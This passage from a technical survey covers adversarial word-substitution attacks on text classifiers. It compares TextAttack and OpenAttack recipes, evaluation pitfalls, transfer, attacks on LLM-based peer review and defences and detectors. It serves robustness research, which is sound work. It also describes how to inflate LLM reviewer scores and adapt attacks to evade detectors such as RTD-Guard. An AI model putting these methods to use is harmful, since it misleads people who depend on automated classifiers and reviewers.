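Reordering a request's parameters generally doesn't change what the request does, so a tester can do it without changing the correct label and doesn't need to rely on a measure of similarity. Luo and colleagues reversed the order in every test request. WADBERT's F1-score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, didn't change, because its design ignores the order of the parameters. The scores of six other detectors fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points on CSIC2010 and by between 3 and 8 on SR-BH2020. These detectors' errors are easier to trust than those in the table, because the edit leaves the content of every parameter intact. To check the edits TextFooler or CLARE makes, a tester could send the altered request to an isolated copy of the website and see whether the attack still works, which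 is a more direct check than any available for a film review.

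## Running the standard attacks in software

Researchers usually run the baseline attacks from a shared library instead of writing them from scratch. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) credits the libraries TextAttack, OpenAttack and PromptBench with making comparisons reproducible. But results are comparable only if researchers use the same library, version and settings, because attacks with the same name can differ in their thresholds and even in the kind of edit they make.

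### How TextAttack builds an attack

A TextAttack recipe is a short script that selects a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. During an attack, these parts work together in a loop:

1. The search method requests edits to the current text.
2. Some constraints, such as the ban on changing stop words, rule out positions before the transformation generates anything.
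3. The transformation generates candidates for the remaining words, and the other constraints discard those that break a rule.
4. The goal function queries the target classifier with the surviving texts, scores them and checks whether any has succeeded.
5. The search method decides which text to continue from. The loop ends when an edit succeeds or no options remain.

The parts are interchangeable, so a user can combine TextFooler's word vectors with beam search and a limit of two changed words in a single command. The library also stores the classifier's output for every text it tries, so it never runs the model twice on the same text. Morris and colleagues found that this caching alone made the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues five times faster.

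The table lists the settings in TextAttack's recipes for four baseline attacks. Each attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, and none may change a stop word or edit the same word twice.

| Recipe | Transformation | Other constraints | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | A random swap, substitution, deletion or insertion of a letter | Edit distance of at most 30 | Greedy, ranking words by marking each as unknown |
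| TextFooler | The 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech, or a noun for a verb and vice versa; angular sentence similarity of at least 0.841 to the previous version, in a 15-word window | Greedy, ranking words by deleting each |
| BAE | BERT's 50 best guesses for the masked word | Same part-of-speech rule; sentence similarity (cosine) of at least 0.936 to the original, in a 15-word window | Greedy, ranking words by deleting each |
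| BERT-Attack | BERT's 8 best predictions with the word visible (48 in older versions) | At most 40% of words changed; sentence similarity (cosine) of at least 0.2 to the original, over the whole text | Greedy, ranking words by marking each as unknown |

TextAttack, a library by Morris and colleagues, has grown from 16 attacks in 2020 to 24 in 2026, but Wang and colleagues' complaint that it lacks newer attacks still holds. The only attack in the library that cites a paper from after 2021 is LEAP, a 2023 variant of particle swarm search. The library is still actively used and developed. Version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026 and is still labeled "alpha" on its release page.

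### TextFooler's thresholds

Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.5, while the TextFooler paper gives 0.7. According to the source notes in TextAttack, they use 0.5 because TextFooler's released code and some tests indicate that value. The lower threshold allows more substitutes, including worse ones.

The part-of-speech rule is also loose enough to let nouns and verbs replace each other. This would permit the change from "offers" to "citations" that Garg and Ramakrishnan found in TextFooler's output.

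The sentence threshold needs a conversion. Angular similarity measures how close two text vectors are by the angle $\theta$ between them, in radians:

$$\text{angular similarity} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

According to the same source notes, TextFooler's original code omits the division by $\pi$. It calculates $1 - \theta$ and requires at least 0.5, so the largest angle it allows is 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. In standard units, this limit is

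$$\cos(0.5) = 0.878 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - \frac{0.5}{\pi} = 0.841$$

The first number is a cosine similarity and the second an angular similarity. TextAttack uses the second, which reproduces the original behaviour.

Omitting the division made the check much stricter. With the division, a minimum of 0.5 would have allowed angles of up to 90° (a cosine of zero), which is hardly a constraint. Correcting the formula but keeping the threshold would therefore make the attack much more permissive.

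The encoder compares only the 15 words around each edit, and the recipe skips this check for texts shorter than 15 words.

Another small difference is that the paper describes deleting each word to measure its importance, while the code replaces it with an out-of-vocabulary marker. A user pointed this out on GitHub, and the reply was that both methods gave similar results.

### BAE's thresholds

Garg and Ramakrishnan's paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8. TextAttack uses 0.936, because BAE's code builds on TextFooler's and has the same missing division. The recipe's developers converted the threshold accordingly:

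$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.8}{\pi} = 0.936$$

This is an angular similarity, but the recipe applies it as a cosine. The result matches neither the paper nor the code.

| Version of BAE's check | Largest angle allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Paper: cosine of at least 0.8 | 36.9° |
| Original code: $1-\theta$ of at least 0.8 | 11.5° |
| TextAttack: cosine of at least 0.936 | 20.6° |

A cosine threshold equivalent to the original code's would be 0.980, so TextAttack is more lenient than that code about a single edit, but it can be stricter about several edits close together. According to emails quoted in the source notes, the original code compares each edited text with the version just before the edit, as TextFooler does, while TextAttack compares it with the original text.

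According to the emails, the original code also lowers the threshold to 0.1 for texts shorter than the window, so almost any change passes. Three of the datasets in the BAE paper consist of sentences averaging 10 to 18 words, so the published threshold of 0.8 can't have limited the attack on many of them.

TextAttack's BAE recipe skips the encoder check for short texts and leaves out the paper's antonym filter. It could therefore change "The food was really good" to "The food was really bad", since both words are adjectives and the sentence is too short for the encoder check. These omissions probably contributed to BAE's poor results with Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers. The recipe also covers only the replacement mode, not the stronger modes that insert words.

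### BERT-Attack's thresholds and split words

Li and colleagues used different similarity thresholds for different datasets in BERT-Attack. According to correspondence quoted in TextAttack, they removed low-scoring texts after the attack finished, with a minimum of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI. TextAttack applies 0.2 to every dataset, which is much looser than the original for long reviews. It also applies the threshold during the search, so the attack can try another substitute if one fails the check. The original procedure discarded any text that failed the final check.

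The limit of 40% of words matches the original for most datasets and was meant to save queries on difficult texts. Like the BAE recipe, this recipe has no antonym filter.

The biggest practical problem is the number of combinations for words that BERT splits into several tokens. TextAttack's older recipe used 48 predictions per token and carried a warning that the attack was "super slow". The default is now 8, and TextAttack recommends a larger number to anyone who wants to stay closer to the paper.

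| Tokens in the word | Combinations with 48 predictions | Combinations with 8 predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2,304 | 64 |
| 3 | 110,592 | 512 |
| 4 | 5,308,416 | 4,096 |

The reduction also affects ordinary words, which now have at most 8 candidates. Fewer candidates weaken the attack, so a software update alone may make a classifier look more robust.

An older version of TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*, the module that generates these candidates, also has a sorting bug. It scores every combination of tokens for plausibility and sorts them but doesn't save the sorted list, so most of this compute-intensive scoring has no effect on the result. The module then takes candidates from the start of the unsorted list, where only the last token varies. For a two-token word, the attack therefore keeps BERT's top prediction for the first token, which will often be the original token,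 and tries different second tokens.

### The same attacks in OpenAttack

OpenAttack is a similar open-source library that launched with 15 attacks and supports several languages. Its versions of the baseline attacks differ considerably from TextAttack's.

| Setting | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug, default edit | Best of several random typos | A look-alike letter |
| DeepWordBug, limit | Edit distance of 30 | Five words |
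| BERT-Attack, predictions per token | 8, formerly 48 | 36 for whole words, 4 for split words |
| BERT-Attack, words changed | At most 40% | About 20% |
| BERT-Attack, sentence similarity | At least 0.2 | No check |
| BAE, words changed | No limit | About 20% |
| BAE, modes | Replace | All four |

A defence could appear effective against one library's version of DeepWordBug but not the other's. For example, a filter that maps look-alike letters to standard ones would undo most of OpenAttack's default edits but none of TextAttack's typos. OpenAttack's version is closer to the published attack in one respect. It ranks the words, changes the top five at once and submits the result, without testing individual edits.

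OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack limits the computation for words split into several tokens by considering four predictions per token and scoring only the first 24 combinations. It also contains two errors that affect results. First, the ranking leaves out the last word of the text, so the attack could never change "good" in "The food was really good". This does little harm in datasets where a full stop counts as the last word. Second, when no substitute for a word lowers the classifier's confidence, the code leaves the last substitute it tried in the text and doesn't count it as a change.

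For BAE, OpenAttack copies the 0.936 threshold and its explanation from TextAttack, so agreement between the two libraries isn't independent evidence that the number is right. AI-Testing, another toolkit, runs TextFooler with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 and 30 candidates per word instead of 50.

### A run from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to test a BERT movie-review classifier with TextFooler. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* gives the command:

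`textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100`

The command hides many decisions, and most of them can change the result.

The developer first chooses the classifier and records its exact identifier, because descriptions can be wrong. One example in the same documentation supposedly attacks a model trained to recognise paraphrased questions, but the model named in the command was trained to judge grammar. The classifier also needs the tokenizer it was trained with. A mismatch can give it the wrong units, causing errors that make it look fragile even without an attack, so the developer should check that its accuracy on unaltered texts is close to the published figure.

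Preparing the texts can introduce further changes. OpenAttack's BERT-Attack and BAE convert everything to lower case, which could change a case-sensitive classifier's label without any word substitution. Attacks that edit a tokenized text can also damage it when they rejoin the tokens. Morris and colleagues cite "aren't" becoming "aren'too", and TextAttack keeps a copy of the original text to avoid this.

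Truncation complicates attacks on long texts. BERT accepts at most 512 sub-word tokens, or roughly 400 words, and a classifier based on it usually ignores the rest. The fake-news articles that Jin and colleagues attacked average 885 words. If an attack changes 40 words near the beginning of an article that long, it changes 10% of what the classifier reads, but the perturbation rate for the whole article is only 4.5%. The attack also uses hundreds of queries to rank words that the classifier ignores. If a newer classifier reads the whole article, TextAttack's BERT-based attacks still find no substitutes for words beyond BERT's limit, so the classifier may look more robust than it is.

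Next, the developer draws a random sample and saves it, so that every attack and classifier faces the same texts. Taking the first 100 texts in a file is risky because some datasets are sorted by label. The size of the sample determines the margin of error. If $s$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of texts attacked, the 95% margin is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about eight points for 100 attacked texts and 2.5 points for 1,000. Wang and colleagues criticise the common practice of testing on a small portion of the data, and attack entire test sets instead. This is practical for single sentences, but it would take a lot of computation for the 25,000 reviews in IMDB's test set, where TextFooler would need over 25 million queries at the rate Jin and colleagues reported.

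Suppose the sample contains 200 reviews and the classifier gets 172 right. The software skips the other 28. When used to compare two classifiers, it therefore attacks each one on a different set of texts. After-attack accuracy avoids this problem because it is computed over all 200 reviews.

The attack then runs on the 172 reviews. DeepWordBug picks its typos at random, so two runs can give different results unless they use the same random seed. For each review, the developer logs the altered text, the number of queries and the reason the attack ended. An attack may succeed, run out of options, hit a time limit or crash. Only running out of options means the search finished without finding an adversarial example.

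AI-Testing stops after five minutes per text by default, while the genetic attack took an average of 43 minutes per IMDB review in Li and colleagues' tests. If the developer counts timeouts as failed attacks, a slower computer can make the classifier look more robust. For example, if 130 of 172 attacks succeed, 30 run out of options and 12 time out, the attack success rate is 76% when timeouts count as failures and 81% when they are excluded.

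| Treatment of the 12 timeouts | Attack success rate | After-attack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 75.6% | 21.0% |
| Left out | 81.3% | 16.0% |
| Counted as successes | 82.6% | 15.0% |

The first and last rows are the limits of what a longer run could have found. Reporting all three counts lets readers work out this range.

Finally, the developer computes the measures from the log and decides whether to average the number of queries over all attacks or only successful ones. If the software stores the classifier's outputs, the number of queries an attack makes can exceed the number the classifier processes, because the attack may try the same text twice. For an attacker who pays for each request, only the number the classifier processes matters.

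### What a report should state

Someone who wants to repeat a run needs to know:

- the library, its version, the recipe and every setting, including defaults, along with the random seed
- the classifier's exact identifier, its tokenizer and its maximum input length
- the dataset and split, how the sample was drawn, and which texts it contains
- any changes to case, punctuation or length before the attack
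- the limits on time and queries, and the number of texts that were skipped, succeeded, ran out of options, timed out or crashed
- accuracy before and after the attack on the same sample, and which texts the other averages include
- where to find the original and altered texts, so that readers can check whether the labels still hold

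## What the attacks show about classifiers and defences

An attack tries only a small part of its search space, so it can miss adversarial examples that a better search would find. After-attack accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attack in the same space.

### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 1,000 texts, of which the classifier labels 900 correctly. Attack A succeeds on 600 of those 900, attack B succeeds on 500, and both succeed on 400.

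| Attack | Texts broken | Still correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 600 | 300 | 30% |
| B | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| A and B together | 600 + 500 − 400 = 700 | 200 | 20% |

A tester who runs only A would report 30%, although B breaks 100 of those 300 surviving texts. The tester also can't work out the 20% figure from the other two. Both attacks must break at least 200 of the 900 available texts in common, and A could break all 500 of the texts that B breaks. The combined accuracy could therefore be anything from 0% to 30%, so the tester needs a record of which texts each attack broke.

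The upper bound holds only if the altered texts keep their correct labels. If the changes make a different label correct for some texts, the tester counts correct answers as errors and the reported accuracy can be too low.

Certified methods give a lower bound. They prove that no permitted edit to a particular text can change its label, and the share of texts that are correctly labelled and come with such a proof is the certified accuracy. For the same texts and the same search space,

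$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy against the best attack} \;\leq\; \text{after-attack accuracy}$$

If a certified method could prove 120 of the 1,000 texts safe, the classifier's accuracy against the best attack would be between 12% and 20%. The other 80 surviving texts would be undecided.

Interval bound propagation, one family of certified methods, starts with a range of values that covers the vectors of a word and all its permitted substitutes. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that the network could produce. If the calculated range for the probability of the correct label in a two-label task is 0.55 to 0.97, the label can't change, so the text is certified. If the range is 0.45 to 0.97, the method can't certify the text, even though there may be no combination of substitutes that lowers the probability to 0.45. The lower bound is pessimistic because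 the ranges include many vectors that don't belong to any word.

Training a network to have narrow ranges also lowers its accuracy on unaltered text. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on IMDB, a convolutional network trained this way got 81.7% of unaltered reviews right, compared with 89.7% after ordinary training. But its accuracy under PWWS was 75.9%, up from 0.6%.

The two bounds are easy to confuse. Bouri and Saoud describe 84.3% as the "certified robust accuracy" of their method on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. But 84.3% is also their networks' accuracy under a particle swarm attack, and 16.7 points is the gap between the two methods under that attack for one type of network. The 84.3% figure therefore seems to be an upper bound. PWWS, which uses a different synonym list, reduced the same networks' accuracy to about 76%.

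### How few words can change a decision

BERT-Attack flipped the predicted labels of most IMDB reviews by changing about 4% of their words. Li and colleagues, who developed it, conclude that the classifiers tend to rely on only a few words when labelling a long review. In one of their examples, a viewer complains that a television adaptation altered the facts "to make the story more 'horrible'". Replacing "story" with "plot" changed the predicted label from negative to positive, though neither word describes the adaptation's quality.

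A successful attack is good evidence that a few words can decide the label, but weaker evidence that the classifier usually ignores the rest, because the attack tries hundreds of edits and reports the ones that worked. If a review is already close to the decision boundary, a small change may be enough to flip its label, and many different words could produce that change.

Pruthi and colleagues found through exhaustive search that a single typo was enough to make BERT mislabel about half of the short movie reviews it had classified correctly.

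Pre-trained models such as BERT are somewhat harder to fool with word substitutions than older networks. The table gives BERT-Attack's results for Yelp reviews and MNLI sentence pairs. ESIM is an older network that encodes the two sentences in each pair separately.

| Dataset | Target classifier | Accuracy | Success rate | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% → 1.1% | 98.9% | 4.7% |
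| Yelp | BERT | 95.6% → 5.1% | 94.7% | 4.1% |
| Yelp | Larger BERT | 97.9% → 8.2% | 91.6% | 4.1% |
| MNLI | ESIM | 76.2% → 9.6% | 87.4% | 21.7% |
| MNLI | BERT | 85.1% → 7.9% | 90.7% | 8.8% |
| MNLI | Larger BERT | 86.4% → 13.2% | 84.7% | 7.4% |

The attack's success rate was three points lower on Yelp and six points lower on MNLI against the larger version of BERT, but both models were still wrong on most texts. ESIM is a partial exception to the advantage of pre-training. The attack had to change more than twice as many words to fool it as to fool BERT, so a tester who allowed only 10% of words to change might well find ESIM more robust. The word-level LSTM was also more robust than BERT to typos in Pruthi and colleagues' tests.

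The choice of pre-trained model can greatly affect robustness. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked five Bangla sentiment classifiers, all already trained on adversarial examples. BAE succeeded on 40.2% of texts against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and on 58.6% and 64.2% against two models built specifically for Bangla. MuRIL was also the most robust to TextFooler. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that its broader sub-word vocabulary explains this, but they haven't tested the explanation. They also trained each model only once and relied on an automatic similarity score to check the altered texts.

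### Transfer between classifiers

An attacker who can't query the target may be able to attack a similar classifier instead and send the resulting texts to the target. The two most relevant papers differ on how well this works for text classification. Gao and colleagues report that DeepWordBug's texts can also evade models similar to the one they were made for. Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack's texts transferred in the sentence-pair task but much less well between review classifiers.

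The next table shows how accurately each model labelled texts that BERT-Attack had made for a different one.

| Texts made for | Tested on | IMDB | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Older network | 78% | 59% |
| Larger BERT | Older network | 75% | 60% |
| Older network | BERT | 83% | 60% |
| Larger BERT | BERT | 71% | 45% |
| Older network | Larger BERT | 87% | 59% |
| BERT | Larger BERT | 86% | 43% |

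The older network is an LSTM for IMDB and ESIM for MNLI. BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews was 90.9%. Texts made for the larger BERT lowered it by 20 points, and a direct attack lowered it by nearly 80. If the accuracies all come from comparable samples, between 9% and 22% of correctly classified IMDB reviews transferred. For MNLI the range was 21% to 50%, and the two BERT models were the most vulnerable to each other's texts.

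Some of the disagreement may be due to when the attacks stop. BERT-Attack stops as soon as the target model's prediction changes, so the altered text may be only just past that model's decision boundary, and another model may still classify it correctly. DeepWordBug uses its full budget of typos, which turn words into "unknown" tokens for any word-level model, not only the one it queried.

Some of the transfer on MNLI may be spurious. Human readers were much less accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, so some edits probably changed the correct label. A good classifier would change its answer on those pairs, and this would count as a successful transfer. High transfer can therefore indicate bad adversarial examples as well as a weakness that classifiers share.

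### Large language models as classifiers

A developer can fine-tune a large language model to classify texts or prompt it for an answer. Fine-tuning produces a classifier that outputs a probability for each label, which the standard attacks can use. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and BERT on SST-2 and ran three attacks on the whole test set.

| Attack | BERT accuracy | Success rate | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Success rate |
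| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 92.1% → 6.3% | 93% | 93.5% → 5.7% | 94% |
| PWWS | 92.1% → 13.8% | 85% | 93.5% → 16.9% | 82% |
| TextBugger | 92.1% → 30.4% | 67% | 93.5% → 34.7% | 63% |

Qwen2.5 was slightly more robust to two of the attacks and slightly less robust to the third. Several years of progress in language models made little difference to how easily these attacks could fool a fine-tuned sentiment classifier.

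Prompted models are harder to compare because the result depends on what feedback the attacker gets. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, an attack without feedback almost never fooled GPT-4o, while one that revised each text using the model's answers succeeded on about half or more.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, tested attacks on automated peer review, where an attacker has an obvious motive. They had four language models score research papers on eight aspects, including originality, soundness and clarity, then used standard attacks to try to raise the scores. The papers came from a set of 523 submitted to a machine-learning conference between 2020 and 2023.

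A whole paper is too long to search word by word, so Lin and colleagues first had the model review the unaltered paper, then looked for wording that appeared in both the paper and the review. They assumed the model had attended to those passages and let the attacks edit only them. For each paper, they kept the edited version with the highest total score and counted a success if that score was at least one point above the original total.

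The first figure in each cell is the success rate, and the second is the average rise in the total.

| Model | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87%, 3.44 | 89%, 3.77 | 87%, 3.59 |
| GPT-4o | 90%, 4.41 | 92%, 4.71 | 89%, 4.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81%, 2.56 | 85%, 2.98 | 71%, 2.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91%, 3.55 | 91%, 3.94 | 90%, 4.17 |

These success rates aren't comparable with those for sentiment or news classifiers. An attack only had to raise the total of eight scores by one point, which is a low threshold, and it didn't have to change the decision to accept or reject a paper. Even the largest average rise was only about 0.6 points per aspect.

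These attacks also introduce selection bias, because they made between 43 and 66 queries per paper and kept the best result. If a model's scores vary a little from one run to the next, the highest of 50 will usually beat the first even if the edits do nothing. Lin and colleagues found the rises statistically significant, but a significance test on the selected scores can't separate the effect of the edits from that of picking the maximum. A fairer control would submit the unaltered paper just as many times and keep its highest score. Typos and synonyms gave similar results, which would fit either explanation.

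None of these experiments isolates the effect of model size. GPT-4o's scores rose more than those of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini under every attack, so the more capable model was no more robust here. Llama was the hardest of the four to influence, but it differs from the others in much more than size. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

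### Training on adversarial examples

The most obvious defence is to attack the classifier, add the altered texts to its training data with their original labels, and retrain it. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

Li and colleagues added adversarial examples from BERT-Attack to BERT's MNLI training data. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack also had to change 10.5% of the words instead of 8.8%. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, added texts from TextFooler and TFAdjusted to a movie-review classifier's training data and found no significant change in robustness. For typos, Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy by about one point against a single edit but lowered it against two.

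Part of the gain on MNLI may come from wrong labels. If an edit changes the correct label, retraining on the edited text with the old label teaches the classifier to ignore a word that matters. The next round of attacks will contain similar edits, and the classifier will seem more robust because it gives the old label, which the test wrongly counts as correct.

Wang and colleagues added between one and four altered versions of every SST-2 training text. Robustness generally improved with more versions, but the gains levelled off at three or four per text.

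Training on more varied examples also helps, though not by much. Ahmed and colleagues trained their Bangla models on paraphrases, on texts translated into English and back, or on examples from all their attacks. BAE's success rate was 56.2% after training on paraphrases and 51.7% after training on examples from all the attacks. They don't give the rate before this training, so the total benefit is unknown.

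Other methods skip the altered texts and train on altered word vectors. If $X$ stands for the vectors of a text, $y$ for its label and $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

The inner part looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage, as an attack on an image would, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to withstand it. Because the altered vectors needn't correspond to real words, this method avoids the slow search for substitutes and doesn't tie the defence to a particular attack.

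### Comparing defences

Researchers test a defence by running several attacks and reporting the usual measures for each, along with accuracy on unaltered texts. The attacks have to run against the defended classifier, because texts made to fool the undefended version would only test whether attacks transfer. A defence could do well on those texts and still be easy to attack directly.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 defences for BERT under the same attack conditions. Attacks had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or above, could consider up to 50 substitutes per word, and could change at most 30% of the words in each AG's News text or 10% in each IMDB review. Each attack ran on 1,000 texts. The table gives accuracy on AG's News for the undefended model and five of the defences.

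| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial examples in training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| FreeLB (altered vectors) | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ (larger changes to vectors) | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
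| RanMASK (random masking) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

FreeLB++ was their improvement on FreeLB, which looks for a damaging $\delta$ in several steps but keeps its length below a small fixed limit. They removed the limit, so after $t$ steps of length $\alpha$, $\delta$ can be as long as $t\alpha$. On AG's News, accuracy under attack was highest with 30 steps, and accuracy on unaltered texts was highest with five. They suggest that too many steps produce vectors unlike those of any real text, so training on those vectors eventually does harm.

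The benchmark also shows why one attack isn't enough to compare defences. Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ is 13 points better than training on adversarial examples, but under BERT-Attack it ranks seventh of the 11 defences. If each defence is rated by its worst result under the three attacks, FreeLB++ is still first, but its lead over training on adversarial examples shrinks to about three points (41.8% against 38.6%). Both figures are upper bounds on accuracy against the three attacks combined.

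On the longer IMDB reviews, training on adversarial examples raised accuracy much less, from 10.3% to 19.0% under TextFooler and from 5.8% to 7.4% under BERT-Attack. The number of possible altered texts grows exponentially with length, so a few examples per review cover hardly any of them. Under the same attacks, FreeLB++ reached 45.3% and 39.9%.

SAFER, DNE and ASCC, three of the defences in the benchmark, use a synonym list to prepare the classifier for substitutions. In the main tests, the attacker and the defender used different lists. When Li and colleagues gave these defences the attacker's list, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. The lower figures are more realistic, because a defender rarely knows the attacker's list.

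Two defences from 2025 show how results have developed since then. Wang and colleagues' method, PuRe, changes the classifier's internal vectors without using any adversarial examples. It finds the direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ that accounts for most of the variation among the vectors in a text, and removes it:

$$\mathbf{X} \leftarrow \mathbf{X} - (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{v}_1)\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}$$

Wang and colleagues reason that an attack can exploit a single dominant direction more easily than many of equal importance. On SST-2, removing the dominant direction raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered texts by about one point. Qwen2.5 improved less, from 5.7% to 9.1% under TextFooler, or to 13.2% with three directions removed. They attribute the smaller gain to newer generative models spreading important information over more directions.

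Bouri and Saoud try to limit how strongly the classifier reacts to any change in its input. They calculate a matrix $\mathcal{M}$ whose entries are upper limits on how fast each output can change with each input. If an edit changes the inputs by $\delta$, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \;\leq\; \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Training keeps the entries of $\mathcal{M}$ small, alongside the usual goal of getting the labels right.

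The 90.6% they report under TextFooler is about twice FreeLB++'s 45.3%, but the comparison may not be fair. They say they ran TextFooler with its default settings, but most of the figures for older defences in their table match the 2021 benchmark, which limited the attack to 10% of the words. SAFER's accuracy, however, is 9.5% in their table and 39.5% in the benchmark, which suggests that the rows don't all come from the same test.

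### Attacks adapted to the defence

A standard attack may fail because the classifier has few adversarial examples left, or because the defence removes the information the attack uses to find them. The accuracy figure looks the same in both cases. The 2021 benchmark contains a clear example of the second case.

SAFER makes many copies of each text, replaces words in them with random synonyms and classifies every copy. It then either averages the raw scores or counts each copy's predicted label as a vote and reports each label's share of the votes as its probability. Li and colleagues tested both versions against TextFooler on AG's News.

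| Defence | Averaged scores | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Switching from averaging probabilities to counting votes more than doubled SAFER's accuracy under attack, and more than tripled that of RanMASK with light masking, with no change to the underlying classifier. Suppose 100 copies of a review each get a 0.95 probability of being positive, and a substitution lowers this to 0.80. The average falls to 0.80, so TextFooler keeps the new word and looks for another. If the defence counts votes instead, all 100 copies are still positive and the score doesn't change, so TextFooler discards the substitution and never builds up the three or four changes that together would have flipped the label.

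Heavy masking makes the copies differ more, so their votes are less often unanimous and the attack keeps more of the information that guides its search. This probably explains the smaller gap in the last row.

Voting may give some real protection, since an attacker who sees only the votes has a harder search. But it mostly hides adversarial examples from score-based attacks, so Li and colleagues recommend averaging the scores in any test meant to prove a defence works.

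To adapt an attack to the voting, a tester could run TextFooler on the averaged version and submit the resulting texts to the voting version, which will usually predict the same label. The tester could also use an attack that needs only the predicted label. Pruthi and colleagues similarly adapted their attack to spelling correction by letting the attacker query the corrector and classifier together.

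Bouri and Saoud's defence needs a test of this kind. It trains the classifier to react less to small changes, which makes the label harder to change but also shrinks the score changes that guide TextFooler's search. They tested it with standard attacks, so it isn't clear how much of the 90.6% comes from each effect. Transferring texts from an undefended BERT, or trying substitutes without requiring each one to lower the score, would help separate the two effects. PuRe raises a similar question because it calculates the dominant direction with a randomised method. If the scores vary between queries, an attack could repeat each query and average the scores.

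No fixed set of attacks can prove that a defence is robust, since a new attack may still defeat it. But a defence that has survived an attack designed around its mechanism has passed a much harder test than one that has only survived the default attacks in a software library.

### Detecting altered texts

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to recognise altered texts before anyone acts on the label. Zhu and colleagues' detector, RTD-Guard, uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. This is close to what a word-substitution attack does. The detector works as follows:

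1. ELECTRA gives every sub-word token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier with the original text and the masked one.
4. If the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3, it flags the text.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. This changed the classifier's prediction from science and technology to world news, with a probability of 0.54. After masking, the classifier gave science and technology a probability of 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for world news. Confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, so the detector would flag the item.

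Zhu and colleagues tested the detector RTD-Guard on texts that TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TFAdjusted had altered to fool BERT classifiers. When they set the threshold so that RTD-Guard wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered texts, it caught between 96% and 100% of the altered ones. A detector that uses GPT-2 to flag improbable text caught 69.5% of the news items altered by TextFooler but only 23.0% of those altered by BAE, which are more fluent. RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of the TextFooler items and 98.1% of the BAE items.

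An alternative is to mask the words with the largest gradients, which most affect the classifier's output. This works almost as well in many of the tests, but it requires white-box access and causes more false alarms as the number of masked words increases. In an unaltered review, the most important words usually express the opinion, so hiding several of them changes the prediction. The words ELECTRA rates as least natural in ordinary text tend to be names and rare terms, which affect the prediction less.

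A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If 100 of every 10,000 incoming texts were adversarial, a detector with these rates would catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 11 would be genuine. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

The attacks in these tests also used no information about the detector. An attacker who suspected its use could run ELECTRA, which is publicly available, and reject any substitute it flags. The attacker could also keep editing after the label changes. RTD-Guard relies partly on adversarial examples being close to the decision boundary, which is where attacks that stop at the first success tend to leave them. A text that the classifier mislabels with high confidence might keep that label when the detector masks five tokens. The reported detection rates are therefore upper bounds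 too, in the sense that an adapted attack could only lower them.

### Testing by kind and degree of edit

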